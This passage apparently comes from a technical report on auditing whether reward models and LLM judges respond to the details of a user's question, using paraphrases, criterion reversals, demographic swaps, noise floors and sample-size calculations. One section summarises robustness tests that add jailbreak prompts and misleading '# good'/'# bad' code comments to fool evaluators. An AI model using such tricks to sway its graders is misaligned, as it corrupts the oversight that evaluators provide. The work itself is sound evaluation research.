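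Two features make the criterion scores higher than they would be in an audit of question use. The prompt for LLM judges puts the criterion in the judge instructions, where it is hard to miss, rather than in the question. The answers also tend to share vocabulary with their criteria, so an evaluator can often pick the right one by matching words such as "economic". Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the pairs fairly easy to avoid ambiguous ones.

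A dataset can supply context with each item and still be unsuitable for this test. Preference Bench also supplies a criterion with each item, but the same answer usually wins with or without it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criterion and 86.0% with it.

Pitis and colleagues also tried a harsher reversal on 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They added a criterion stating that the user wanted examples of bad answers and that poor answers should get higher ratings. UltraRM's agreement with the human preferences fell only from 77.1% to 71.9%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. A complete reversal would have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's agreement to 28.0%.

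UltraRM followed 87.6% of the ordinary criteria, which seems to conflict with its Chatbot Arena result. One plausible explanation is that the answers in the ordinary pairs were about equally good, so even a small response to the criterion was enough to change the verdict. In Chatbot Arena, one answer was often clearly better, so the criterion had to outweigh a strong existing preference. An auditor should therefore include pairs in which the more polished answer is the wrong choice under one version of the question.

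### Reversing a user's history

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that adapt to individual users. These models receive examples of the user's past choices, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and then score two new answers. The researchers swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in some of the examples and left all the text unchanged. Only 14% of the previously correct verdicts changed.

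The models did use the examples. On one dataset, a Qwen-based model reached 97.1% training accuracy with them and 48.4% without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models pick up other clues from the history, such as the topics a user has asked about, but fail to connect each label with its answer. An evaluator can therefore depend heavily on part of its input without understanding it, and removing that part would not reveal the problem.

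A perfect model might not change every verdict in this test. Someone with the opposite tastes might still prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and swapping only some of the labels may leave the user's tastes unclear. Without a human check of which verdicts should reverse, we don't know exactly how high the 14% should be, although it looks very low.

### Missing a constraint or failing to check it

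When an evaluator fails a pair, it may have overlooked the detail, or noticed it but been unable to tell which answer satisfied it. Wen and colleagues' benchmark helps separate these explanations. It covers 842 instructions, including constraints from earlier turns and system prompts, though it doesn't reverse any questions. One model wrote all the answers to each instruction, which limits differences in style. People then marked whether each answer met each constraint.

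In one setup, judges saw the instruction and ranked the answers by comparing them overall. In the other, they also received a list of the constraints and checked them one by one. The table shows Kendall's correlation between their rankings and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Evaluator | Overall: single turn | Overall: earlier turns | Overall: system prompt | With list: single turn | With list: earlier turns | With list: system prompt |
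|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 | – | – | – |

The list made little difference to these three judges on single-turn instructions, but it raised every score by 0.07 or more for constraints in earlier turns and system prompts. This suggests that the judges could check many of these constraints but often failed to find them or give them enough weight. However, the two methods also differ in that one compares answers in pairs and the other assesses them separately.

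Checking is imperfect even with the list. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, averaged 0.61, compared with 0.76 for people. No dedicated reward model averaged more than 0.2 in the overall comparison.

An auditor can use the same approach on failed pairs by asking the judge whether each answer meets the edited requirement. If the judge correctly labels the almond cake as containing nuts but still recommends it to the user who asked for a cake without them, the judge can check the requirement but isn't applying it.

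## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

The auditor can also reword the question so that the same answer is still better, unlike in a verdict-changing edit. The auditor leaves both answers unchanged and counts how often the verdict changes anyway. For example, "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" and "What's the best way to store basil after cutting it?" mean the same thing. If an evaluator prefers the answer that recommends a glass of water for one wording and the answer that recommends the freezer for the other, it is reacting to the wording.

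With an LLM judge, the auditor can also reword the judge instructions. Rewording the instructions and rewording the user's question are both called prompt sensitivity tests, so they are easy to confuse. Changing "Which response is better?" to "Choose the stronger response" shows whether the judge's verdicts depend on how the developer phrased the task, but not how the judge treats the user's question. A developer can address sensitivity to the instructions by settling on one wording, but that remedy doesn't work for questions because users will phrase them in many different ways.

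### What reWordBench changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Nine follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. The other nine each apply to one subject, for example by swapping the answer formats in mathematics or adding a jailbreak prompt (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to a harmful request. The researchers tested the changes on seven reward models and three generative ones from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

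Only eight of the 28 transformations change the question alone. Fifteen change the question and both answers, and five change only the answers. Some of the largest drops in accuracy come from those five, which don't test how the model reads the question. For example, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 22% when the researchers added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct code and "# good" to each line of the wrong code.

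The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models when only the question changes. Rot-13 and Rot-2 are ciphers that shift each letter by 13 or 2 places, and the evaluator gets a short explanation of the cipher. The last two rows cover safety questions, where the evaluator should prefer a refusal.

| Change to the question | GRM 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | URM 8B | Skywork Critic 70B | Self-taught evaluator 70B |
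|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 91 | 87 | 95 | 92 |
| Preferred answer quoted before it, with a request to ignore it | 58 | 82 | 44 | 81 | 87 |
| Preferred answer quoted after it, with a request to ignore it | 73 | 83 | 58 | 84 | 82 |
| Rot-13 | 28 | 66 | 65 | 86 | 78 |
| Rot-2 | 19 | 60 | 64 | 80 | 67 |
| None (safety questions) | 89 | 91 | 87 | 92 | 91 |
| One of four jailbreak prompts | 58 | 90 | 75 | 89 | 8 |

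None of these changes is an ordinary rewording. A user who pastes in a text and asks the model to ignore it may not want the same text back, so an evaluator has some reason to mark down an answer that repeats it. The ciphers test whether the evaluator can decode the question. If it can't, it has little information about what was asked, and an accuracy of 60% to 66% is unsurprising. (The Rot-2 prompt that Wu and colleagues print also describes the shift as 13 places instead of 2, which may explain part of the extra loss.) GRM's 19% is stranger, because losing information should push accuracy towards the response-only level, not far below chance. The encoded text must be making GRM prefer the worse answers.

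The paraphrase test is closer to ordinary use. Skywork Llama 8B fell from 91% to 75%, URM fell from 85% to 73%, and five other models lost between 8 and 15 points. But Llama 3 70B reworded both answers as well as the question, each separately. It could have removed a fault from the worse answer or added one to the better answer, and Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks that the meaning was preserved. These losses therefore can't show how much the wording of the question matters.

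### Rewording only the question

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did isolate the question. Qwen3-8B wrote three paraphrases of each HelpSteer2 question, and seven reward models scored the original answers under each one. Their measure of stability is

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of an answer's score across the three paraphrases}}{\text{total variance of the scores}}.$$

Reliability was between 0.95 and 0.99. The table converts it into a typical shift, the square root of one minus the reliability, and repeats each model's penalty for a related but wrong question. The shift and the penalty are both in standard deviations.

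| Reward model | Reliability | Typical shift from rewording | Related-task penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.95 | 0.22 | 2.55 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.17 | 2.16 |
| URM 8B | 0.97 | 0.17 | 2.16 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 1.90 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.77 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.08 |

Swapping in a related but wrong question changes every model's scores at least about ten times as much as a paraphrase does. The models whose scores change least under paraphrase also tend to react least to the wrong question, and Tulu-3's scores change least in both tests. The sample is only seven models, three of them from one family, but the pattern fits the earlier point that an evaluator can do well on a rewording test by ignoring the question.

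Skywork Llama 8B and URM appear in both studies. Their reliabilities here are 0.95 and 0.97, but they lost 16 and about 11 points of accuracy in reWordBench. The reworded answers probably explain much of the difference, although reliability and loss of accuracy are also different measures.

Reliability compares the effect of rewording with the variation among all scores, including differences between questions that don't affect any verdict. For Skywork Llama 8B, 45% of the variance lies between questions and 55% within them. Suppose rewording moves the scores of two answers to the same question independently. The 5% of variance due to wording is then part of that 55%, so the reward gaps under two wordings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.50/0.55 \approx 0.91$. If the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of verdicts that change is

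$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} \approx 14\%.$$

For Tulu-3, the same calculation gives about 8%. If rewording instead moves both scores by the same amount, no verdict changes. A reliability of 0.95 is therefore compatible with no flipped verdicts or with about 14% flipped. Flipping 14% of verdicts would lower accuracy on the same items by less than 14 points, since some flips would correct mistakes, so it couldn't produce a 16-point loss.

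The paraphrases in this check were also fairly easy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rejected any that repeated the original or had fewer than five words, which left 50 of the 519 questions without a valid paraphrase. Those questions were longer, with a median of 113 words against 40, and half came from multi-turn conversations. A 24-billion-parameter judge rated 90% of the remaining 1,407 paraphrases as preserving the task. Leaving out the other 10% changed the average shift by at most 0.016 standard deviations, so faulty paraphrases had little effect on that average.

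### Rewording the judge instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, kept the evaluated material fixed and reworded the judge's instructions. In one pair of instructions, the judge decides whether a statement is "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other, answering yes or no both times. They ran the benchmark, which has 880 items with human labels, on 25 judges.

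They also sent each judge the identical instructions a second time to measure how often its ratings changed without any rewording. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating on 100% of these repeats, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 67%. When the wording changed, Llama gave the same rating for 67% of summaries and DeepSeek for 62%. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33 percentage points for Llama and about 5 for DeepSeek.

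The next table gives the average loss of agreement, in percentage points, after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself. The main figures leave out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Verdict | Loss from rewording | Loss with all results included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 | 5.7 |
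| Better response | A or B | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Ratings show the largest losses. A five-point scale leaves more room for small disagreements, but that is only part of the reason, since coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. The losses on the other tasks are less certain than 25 judges might suggest, because seven come from one vendor and related models may share the same quirks. When the researchers allowed for this, only coherence and factual accuracy showed a loss clearly above 2 points.

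Nobody independent of the benchmark checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some pairs differ in where they put the material or in how hard they are to read. They print all the instructions, so an auditor can check the pairs.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a far larger effect. They took judge prompts from published evaluations, had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each, and ran five models on 12 datasets. Their main measure is kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

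$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated but kept the same proportions. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

With identical prompts and almost no randomness in the models' output, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Across the reworded prompts it fell to 0.24. The paper's breakdown by task and model averages 0.40, not 0.24, so the exact size of the fall is unclear, but it is large either way. For comparison, the paper cites two earlier studies in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators by 0.09 and 0.11, and reports a drop of 0.07 in its own study with ten annotators.

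Part of the contrast with JudgeSense comes from how kappa is calculated. Suppose a judge gives the same yes-or-no verdict under two wordings for 90% of items. If it says "yes" half the time, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If it says "yes" 90% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. A kappa near 0.40 can therefore occur with raw agreement like that in JudgeSense on factual accuracy, where judges gave the same verdict across wordings on 79% to 98% of items. Kappa also treats a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as complete disagreement unless it is weighted.

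The rewordings in Prompt Lottery are also looser. JudgeSense mostly changes a few words in a short instruction, whereas the Claude variants also differ in features such as the role given to the judge. One variant replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a stricter standard for the response. Annotators rated the equivalence of the pairs at 76 out of 100, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable responses to a changed task. This can't explain all of them, since people working from the same variants still agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80.

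When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that makes a model's output more varied, kappa was 0.39. That is about as low as their average across different wordings. An auditor who used this setting and never repeated an input could blame the wording for instability caused by random sampling.

### Finding the unstable verdicts

An auditor can't tell from averages which verdicts to distrust. To help identify them, Ba and colleagues give each majority verdict of a panel of LLM judges a risk score, which they calculate without knowing the right answers. The score rises when the panel has no clear favourite, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what one would predict from the other judges' responses, and when preferences change with the answer order or the judging rubric.

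On LLMBar, the panel was wrong on 37% of items overall but on 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best of four simpler scores lowered the error rate only to 27%. This advantage is tentative because the test sets had only 83 items. The risk score also combines three signals, so it isn't clear how much the response to changes contributes. None of the changes reworded the user's question, but an auditor could add paraphrases of it as another condition and send the verdicts that flip to a person.

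Stable verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge that makes the same mistake under every wording passes any consistency test. Nearly a quarter of the panel's safest LLMBar verdicts were errors.

### Changing only the user's group

Some verdict-preserving edits change the meaning of the question, but only in a detail that shouldn't matter. Demir and colleagues, for example, swapped the race or gender in prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept only those with no race or gender words that would need changing. Scores were about 0.24 points higher on average for the white and male versions, but the typical change in either direction was about twice as large, at 0.51 points for race and 0.44 for gender, so some scores moved the other way. Swapping an equally irrelevant detail, such as the user's home town, would help show how much of this movement is specific to race and gender.

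The part of the shift that all answers share still matters if a developer filters a dataset with one cut-off score, because more of the answers to white or male users would pass.

Whether the score *should* change depends on the request. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes, using a policy they developed with domain experts and applied with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Class | Pairs | Example | What an evaluator should do |
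|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | Keep its verdict |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Favour the answer that fits |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Accept a tailored or a neutral answer |

The researchers treat a pair as dependent if the group changes what a correct answer contains, for example because it alters a health risk. They concede that these labels involve value judgments that people could dispute. An auditor can leave the agnostic pairs out of the flip rate, since for those pairs neither keeping nor changing the verdict is clearly a mistake.

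Ordinary paraphrases can also change what a question implies, though less. "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" and "What is the recommended post-harvest storage protocol for basil?" have nearly the same literal meaning, but the second sounds like it comes from a commercial grower. An evaluator that prefers a more technical answer for the second may be using the question correctly.

Demir and colleagues also trained policies on these rewards. They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that mentioned no people, then used reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others in the group. This removes any bonus that all the answers share, but not the extra reward for answers tailored to the user's race or gender.

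Ordinary training raised the answers' reward-model scores for helpfulness but made the answers less equal across groups. Of the five training methods in the study, it produced the largest differences in yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups. It also scored lowest with LLM judges that checked whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on the group without being asked.

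The most successful alternative compared both sets of answers under one prompt. Let $x$ be the version that mentions a woman, $y$ an answer to it, and $y'$ an answer to the version that mentions a man. A fixed rule $\tau$ swaps the gender words in $y'$. Training then pushes the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]$$

towards zero, and does the same under the male prompt. Because both rewards come from the same prompt, its shared shift cancels. This method reached about the same reward as ordinary training on held-out prompts and had the best scores from the LLM judges.

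Averaging each answer's reward over the two prompts worked less well. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with 5 and 5. The policy trained this way sometimes added whole paragraphs about the user's group. None of the methods kept the policy as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning.

The methods share the same data and reward model, so changing how training uses the rewards clearly makes a difference. How much of the original problem comes from the reward model's bias is less clear, because the study has no run with an unbiased reward model and the starting policy had been fine-tuned to be neutral, which left it more room to get worse than better.

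### Running the test

1. Choose questions with two fixed answers and a clear human preference between them.
2. Have a language model other than the evaluator write at least three paraphrases of each question. Tell it to keep every number, name, constraint and earlier turn.
3. Show people the original and the paraphrase with both answers. Ask whether the same answer is still better and whether the new wording suggests a different kind of user.
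4. Score the answers under the original question and each paraphrase, with the same judge instructions and formatting. For an LLM judge, run both answer orders.
5. Score the original input again, unchanged, as many times as there are paraphrases.
6. Report the share of verdicts that flip between the original and a paraphrase, and the share that flip between identical runs.

Similarity scores from a language model cannot replace step 3. Subasic and colleagues' instruction variants had average embedding similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, yet kappa ranged from 0 to 0.7, and more similar wordings did not produce more consistent verdicts. The auditor should also report how many questions had no acceptable paraphrase and how they differed from the rest. For example, long questions were missing from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's check.

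An early version of JudgeSense always put the correct answer first in its paired comparisons. Most judges got a perfect stability score, which reflected the fixed answer order rather than any judgment.

For a reward model, the repeat in step 5 is mainly a check on the code. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on different hardware and with different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. It is more informative to split the effect of each paraphrase into a shift that both answers share and a change in the gap between them. Suppose an imaginary model gives these scores:

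| Wording | Glass of water | Freezer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The scores rise by 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the shared shift is 1.4 points and the gap shrinks by 0.4. The verdict stays the same, but another paraphrase with a slightly larger effect on the gap could flip it. The auditor should also count flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately.

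The subtraction needs more care with an LLM judge. A judge that picks its verdicts at random between two options disagrees with itself half the time on identical input and half the time on a paraphrase, so the difference is zero and the judge looks perfectly robust to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same distortion when they ran a judge inside an agent harness, software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. The judge's agreement with itself on identical input fell faster than its agreement across wordings, so rewording seemed to matter less. The auditor should therefore always report both flip rates, not only the difference. If the judge is very noisy, taking the majority verdict from several runs of each wording before comparing them makes the effect of the wording easier to see.

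## Deciding how much sensitivity is enough

An audit might find that an evaluator gets both verdicts right on 60% of verdict-changing pairs and that paraphrases flip 8% of its verdicts. Someone still has to decide whether those rates are good enough.

Published work has no accepted threshold for how strongly verdicts should depend on the question, and the cut-offs researchers use measure other things. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires an LLM judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's, and calls a judge human-like if its average agreement with people is within one standard deviation of the human average. An evaluator could meet both conditions without reading the question if the answers alone predicted people's ratings well enough. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues want a judge to prefer one of two identical answers less than 5% of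 the time, and to choose the answer labelled as better at least 75% of the time.

Even studies of similar effects set different thresholds. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that a judge applies and treated 5 percentage points of extra flips as the smallest effect that matters in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 2 points for reworded judge instructions. *Judge's Verdict* takes its 0.80 threshold from a statistical convention. Usami and colleagues describe their limits as working rules that they have not calibrated to the consequences of mistakes.

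A developer can derive a limit from that cost. Let $s$ be the share of choices in which a detail of the question decides which answer is better, and let $A$ be the evaluator's accuracy on those choices. Missed details then spoil a share $s(1-A)$ of all choices. If the developer can accept at most a share $t$, the evaluator needs

$$A \geq 1 - \frac{t}{s}.$$

If details decide 10% of choices and the developer accepts spoiling 2% of all choices, 80% accuracy on the choices that details decide is enough. If details decide 40%, the same tolerance requires 95% accuracy. People can estimate $s$, the share of choices that details decide, by reading a sample of real requests with their candidate answers. The developer should set the limit before seeing the results, then compare it with four reference points to check whether it is realistic.

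### The noise floor

The lowest reference point is how often verdicts change when the same input is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair, and for 28% of questions more than a fifth did. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Both answers were usually good, which makes flips more likely. The answer order also varied between runs, so position may explain some of the flips.

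These figures count how often a run departs from the majority verdict, but an auditor usually compares one verdict with another. If each run has a 14% chance of departing from the majority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$). The auditor should therefore measure the noise floor the same way as the flips, with the same number of runs on each side of the comparison.

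The noise floor also depends on the answers being compared. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when the Arena-Hard benchmark's LLM judge was rerun unchanged, the outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts where the judge had shown no preference, but on about 5% where its preference was strong. Best-of-n selection is likely to produce many close choices, because all the candidates come from one policy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges were about three times as inconsistent on answers from a single model as on answers from models of varied ability. A noise floor measured on easy pairs would be too low and make the edits look more effective than they are.

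Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate is the usual correction, and it can change which judge looks worst. In Weng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing was reworded. Its average excess over the noise floor was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose noise floor was 0.7%.

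Subtraction understates the effect of an edit when a judge is very noisy. Suppose two identical runs disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, and the edit reverses the judge's usual verdict on a share $t$. If the noise is the same for every pair, the observed flip rate is

$$F = t(1-d) + (1-t)d = d + t(1-2d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{F-d}{1-2d}.$$

With $d = 20\%$ and $t = 50\%$, the auditor observes 50% flips. Subtracting $d$ gives 30%, while the formula recovers the correct 50%. As $d$ approaches 50%, the verdicts lose all information about the edit. Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem in a pilot, where a wrong setting lowered a judge's agreement with itself to 86% and hid the whole effect of rewording. The formula is an approximation, because noise is concentrated in close pairs.

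### Measuring a response against repeat variation

When an evaluator returns scores, an auditor can divide how much the scores change when the prompt is changed by how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *PRISM* (October 2026), Yamamoto and Kuroki did this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for five score levels. They varied Jev's instructions rather than the question, adding instructions to give more or less weight to a property such as length or formality while keeping the article and the summary being rated the same.

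The measure uses the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared change:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{RMS of score changes after the instruction changes}}{\text{RMS of score changes between identical runs}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the new instruction moves scores no more than repetition does. Over 14 properties and 1,600 summaries, the pooled ratio was 2.51, with a 95% interval from 2.40 to 2.63. Ratios for individual properties ranged from 1.24 for hedging to 4.14 for reuse of the article's wording. Neutral instructions added as a control, such as "Take your time and weigh each candidate fairly," moved scores about as much as repetition did, so extra text alone doesn't explain the response. Placebo edits serve the same purpose in an audit of question use.

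A ratio above 1 shows that a response is distinguishable from noise, but not that it is large. Jev's repeat variation was 0.043 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so a ratio of 2.51 corresponds to a change of about 0.11 points. The ratio is also of little use for most reward models, because they return almost the same score each time they score the same input, and dividing by a variation near zero gives even a trivial response a large ratio.

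### Chance, response-only models and people

Beating chance is a weak requirement. In a swap test with four substitutes, chance is 20%, and 400 questions are enough to distinguish a 25% win rate from chance. An evaluator with that win rate would still be nearly useless for detecting mismatches.

A response-only model usually sets a higher bar. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports results for simple predictors trained on surface features of the answers, such as length and punctuation. They chose the preferred answer in 62.4% of pairs from RewardBench and RewardBench 2, 67.4% from MT-Bench's human votes, and 54.7% from RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of the answers. An evaluator that scores 70% on MT-Bench therefore does little better than these predictors. Balanced verdict-changing pairs need no such model, because an evaluator that ignores the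 question scores 0% on them.

People's scores on the same altered questions show how far above a response-only model an evaluator could score. If the response-only model scores 65%, people score 85% and the evaluator scores 75%, the evaluator has closed half of the 20-point gap between the response-only model and people.

A fair human score for this baseline needs annotators who did not help select the items. Chen and colleagues' three annotators confirmed the intended effect of 246 out of 288 edits that were meant to change the verdict, and the researchers dropped the rest. The majority of those annotators is therefore automatically right on every remaining edit.

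Human performance can also be a poor target. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that people gave inconsistent preferences on 33% of pairs in complex tasks when the order of the two answers changed. Where people are that inconsistent, the auditor can instead use constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.

### Comparing score changes between evaluators

A fall of 4 points can't be interpreted without knowing the evaluator's scale, because multiplying every score by 10 would make it a fall of 40 without changing any verdict. Dividing the fall by the standard deviation of the original scores, as the mismatch penalty does, removes this dependence on scale. The result also stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores.

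Standardising doesn't make the results fully comparable, because evaluators can also space out the same ranking differently. Suppose a reward model gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 under their own questions and −1 under wrong ones. Dividing the average drop of 4 by the standard deviation of 0.82 gives a penalty of 4.9. If every score is passed through the sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, the answers keep their order, but the high scores bunch together and the penalty rises to about 16. Win rates and verdict flips don't change, so they are safer for comparing evaluators.

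The standard deviation also depends on the test set, so the same evaluator gets different penalties if one auditor includes many terrible answers and another only good ones. Evaluators should therefore all score the same items. Even then, a shift shared by all answers to a question can inflate the standard deviation.

Standardising within each question removes those shifts. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) does this, then treats two answers as equal if their scores differ by less than 10% of the spread for that question. It uses 10% because that threshold gave the strongest baseline in most settings. When all the answers are nearly equal, scaling by the spread enlarges differences that may not matter.

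Removing the shifts can also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took each score and subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same question. This didn't change how answers to the same question ranked, so it couldn't affect best-of-n. But when they kept the top 30% of answers across all questions, the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. An audit for data filtering should therefore test the scores exactly as the filter will use them.

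### Reading sensitivity and stability together

An evaluator that never changes its verdict passes every stability test, so *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable judge. Tests that only count changed verdicts are also insufficient, because an evaluator that changes its verdict after every edit would pass them.

Chen and colleagues measured stability and sensitivity in seven LLM judges that decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They edited the claim, which corresponds to the answer rather than the question. Stability was the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity was the share of meaningful edits that changed it. Because a judge can often become more sensitive by becoming less stable, they set a cut-off on each judge's ratings that kept stability at 0.90 or above. At those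 cut-offs, the judges averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest stability, 0.979, and had the lowest sensitivity, 0.093.

The table below adapts their approach to edited questions. This report proposes it as a reading aid, not as an established standard. *Wanted flips* are the share of verdict-changing pairs for which the evaluator gets both verdicts right. *Unwanted flips* are the share of verdict-preserving edits after which the evaluator switches its verdict.

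| | Few unwanted flips | Many unwanted flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Many wanted flips** | Applies the details and tolerates rewording | Applies the details but also reacts to wording |
| **Few wanted flips** | Ignores the question, or gives its details too little weight | Reacts to wording or is noisy, without applying the details |

The intended use sets the limit for wanted flips. If it requires 85% accuracy, the share of pairs with both verdicts right must exceed the share with both wrong by at least 70 points, because the difference equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is accuracy. For unwanted flips, the auditor can compare the evaluator's flip rate with its own noise floor and with the flip rate of people who judge the same paraphrases.

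Combining the two rates into one score hides the difference between these faults. If the score is the average of wanted flips and stability, an evaluator that ignores the question has 0% wanted flips and 100% stability, so it gets 50%.

Weng and colleagues' combined score has a related problem. It rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile", although rewording the policy flipped no more of the model's verdicts than repetition did. The low rating comes from a component that counts flips on clear cases without subtracting the noise floor, so much of the rating may be due to noise.

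### Sample size and intervals

For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 0.92 on 400 questions has a standard error of about 0.014, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.89 to 0.95. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

Several results from one question aren't independent. If 400 questions have two answers each and the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 results carry only as much information as 533 independent ones. The auditor can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples questions:

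1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement.
2. Keep all the answers, substitutes, paraphrases, answer orders and repeats that belong to each drawn question.
3. Recalculate the whole measure, including any standard deviation or filtering cut-off.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two evaluators, the auditor uses the same draws for both and takes the interval of the difference.

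The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample also contains none. Usami and colleagues found no preference between identical answers in 102 trials and used an exact binomial calculation to show that the true rate could still be as high as 2.9%. With two such errors in 102 trials, the upper limit is about 6%, so they could not conclude that the rate was below 5%.

An evaluator should pass only if the lower end of its uncertainty interval, not just its average, meets the required rate. One of Usami and colleagues' judges chose the better answer 79.4% of the time under strict instructions, but missed the 75% requirement because its lower bound was 74.5%. An auditor needs a little over 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that an evaluator with a true rate of 85% exceeds 80%.

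Small tests also produce inconclusive results that look like good ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect each of their comparisons could reliably detect, about 2.8 standard errors. The estimated effect was smaller than that in 36 of the 87 comparisons they considered readable. They treat those results as uninformative, not as evidence that rewording has no effect.

Averages can hide weak areas too. In a larger test with 485 items, another of Usami and colleagues' judges met both requirements overall. But on the items with precise instructions, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 cases under the strict instructions, with ties counted as failures. The auditor therefore needs enough pairs for each important type of edit.

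### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company runs a household-advice assistant that writes eight answers to each request and shows the best one. The company also wants to train on the top-scoring 30% of a collection of forum questions and answers. It is considering two evaluators. Evaluator T is a reward model, and evaluator D is an LLM judge that rates each answer from 0 to 100 against the requirements in the question.

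The company sets its limits first. For best-of-8, people read 500 logged requests and find that a detail of the question decides the best answer in 20% of them. The company accepts wrong choices caused by missed details in 3% of all requests, so the evaluator needs an accuracy of $1 - 0.03/0.20 = 85\%$ on the requests where a detail decides the best answer.

For filtering, the company wants at most 1% of the filtered data to be answers that belong to a different question. In a sample of the forum answers, 12% were mismatched in this way, usually with a nearby question on the same subject. The filter keeps 30% of all answers, so if a share $m$ of the mismatched ones passes, they make up $0.12m/0.30 = 0.4m$ of the filtered data. This means $m$ can be at most 2.5%.

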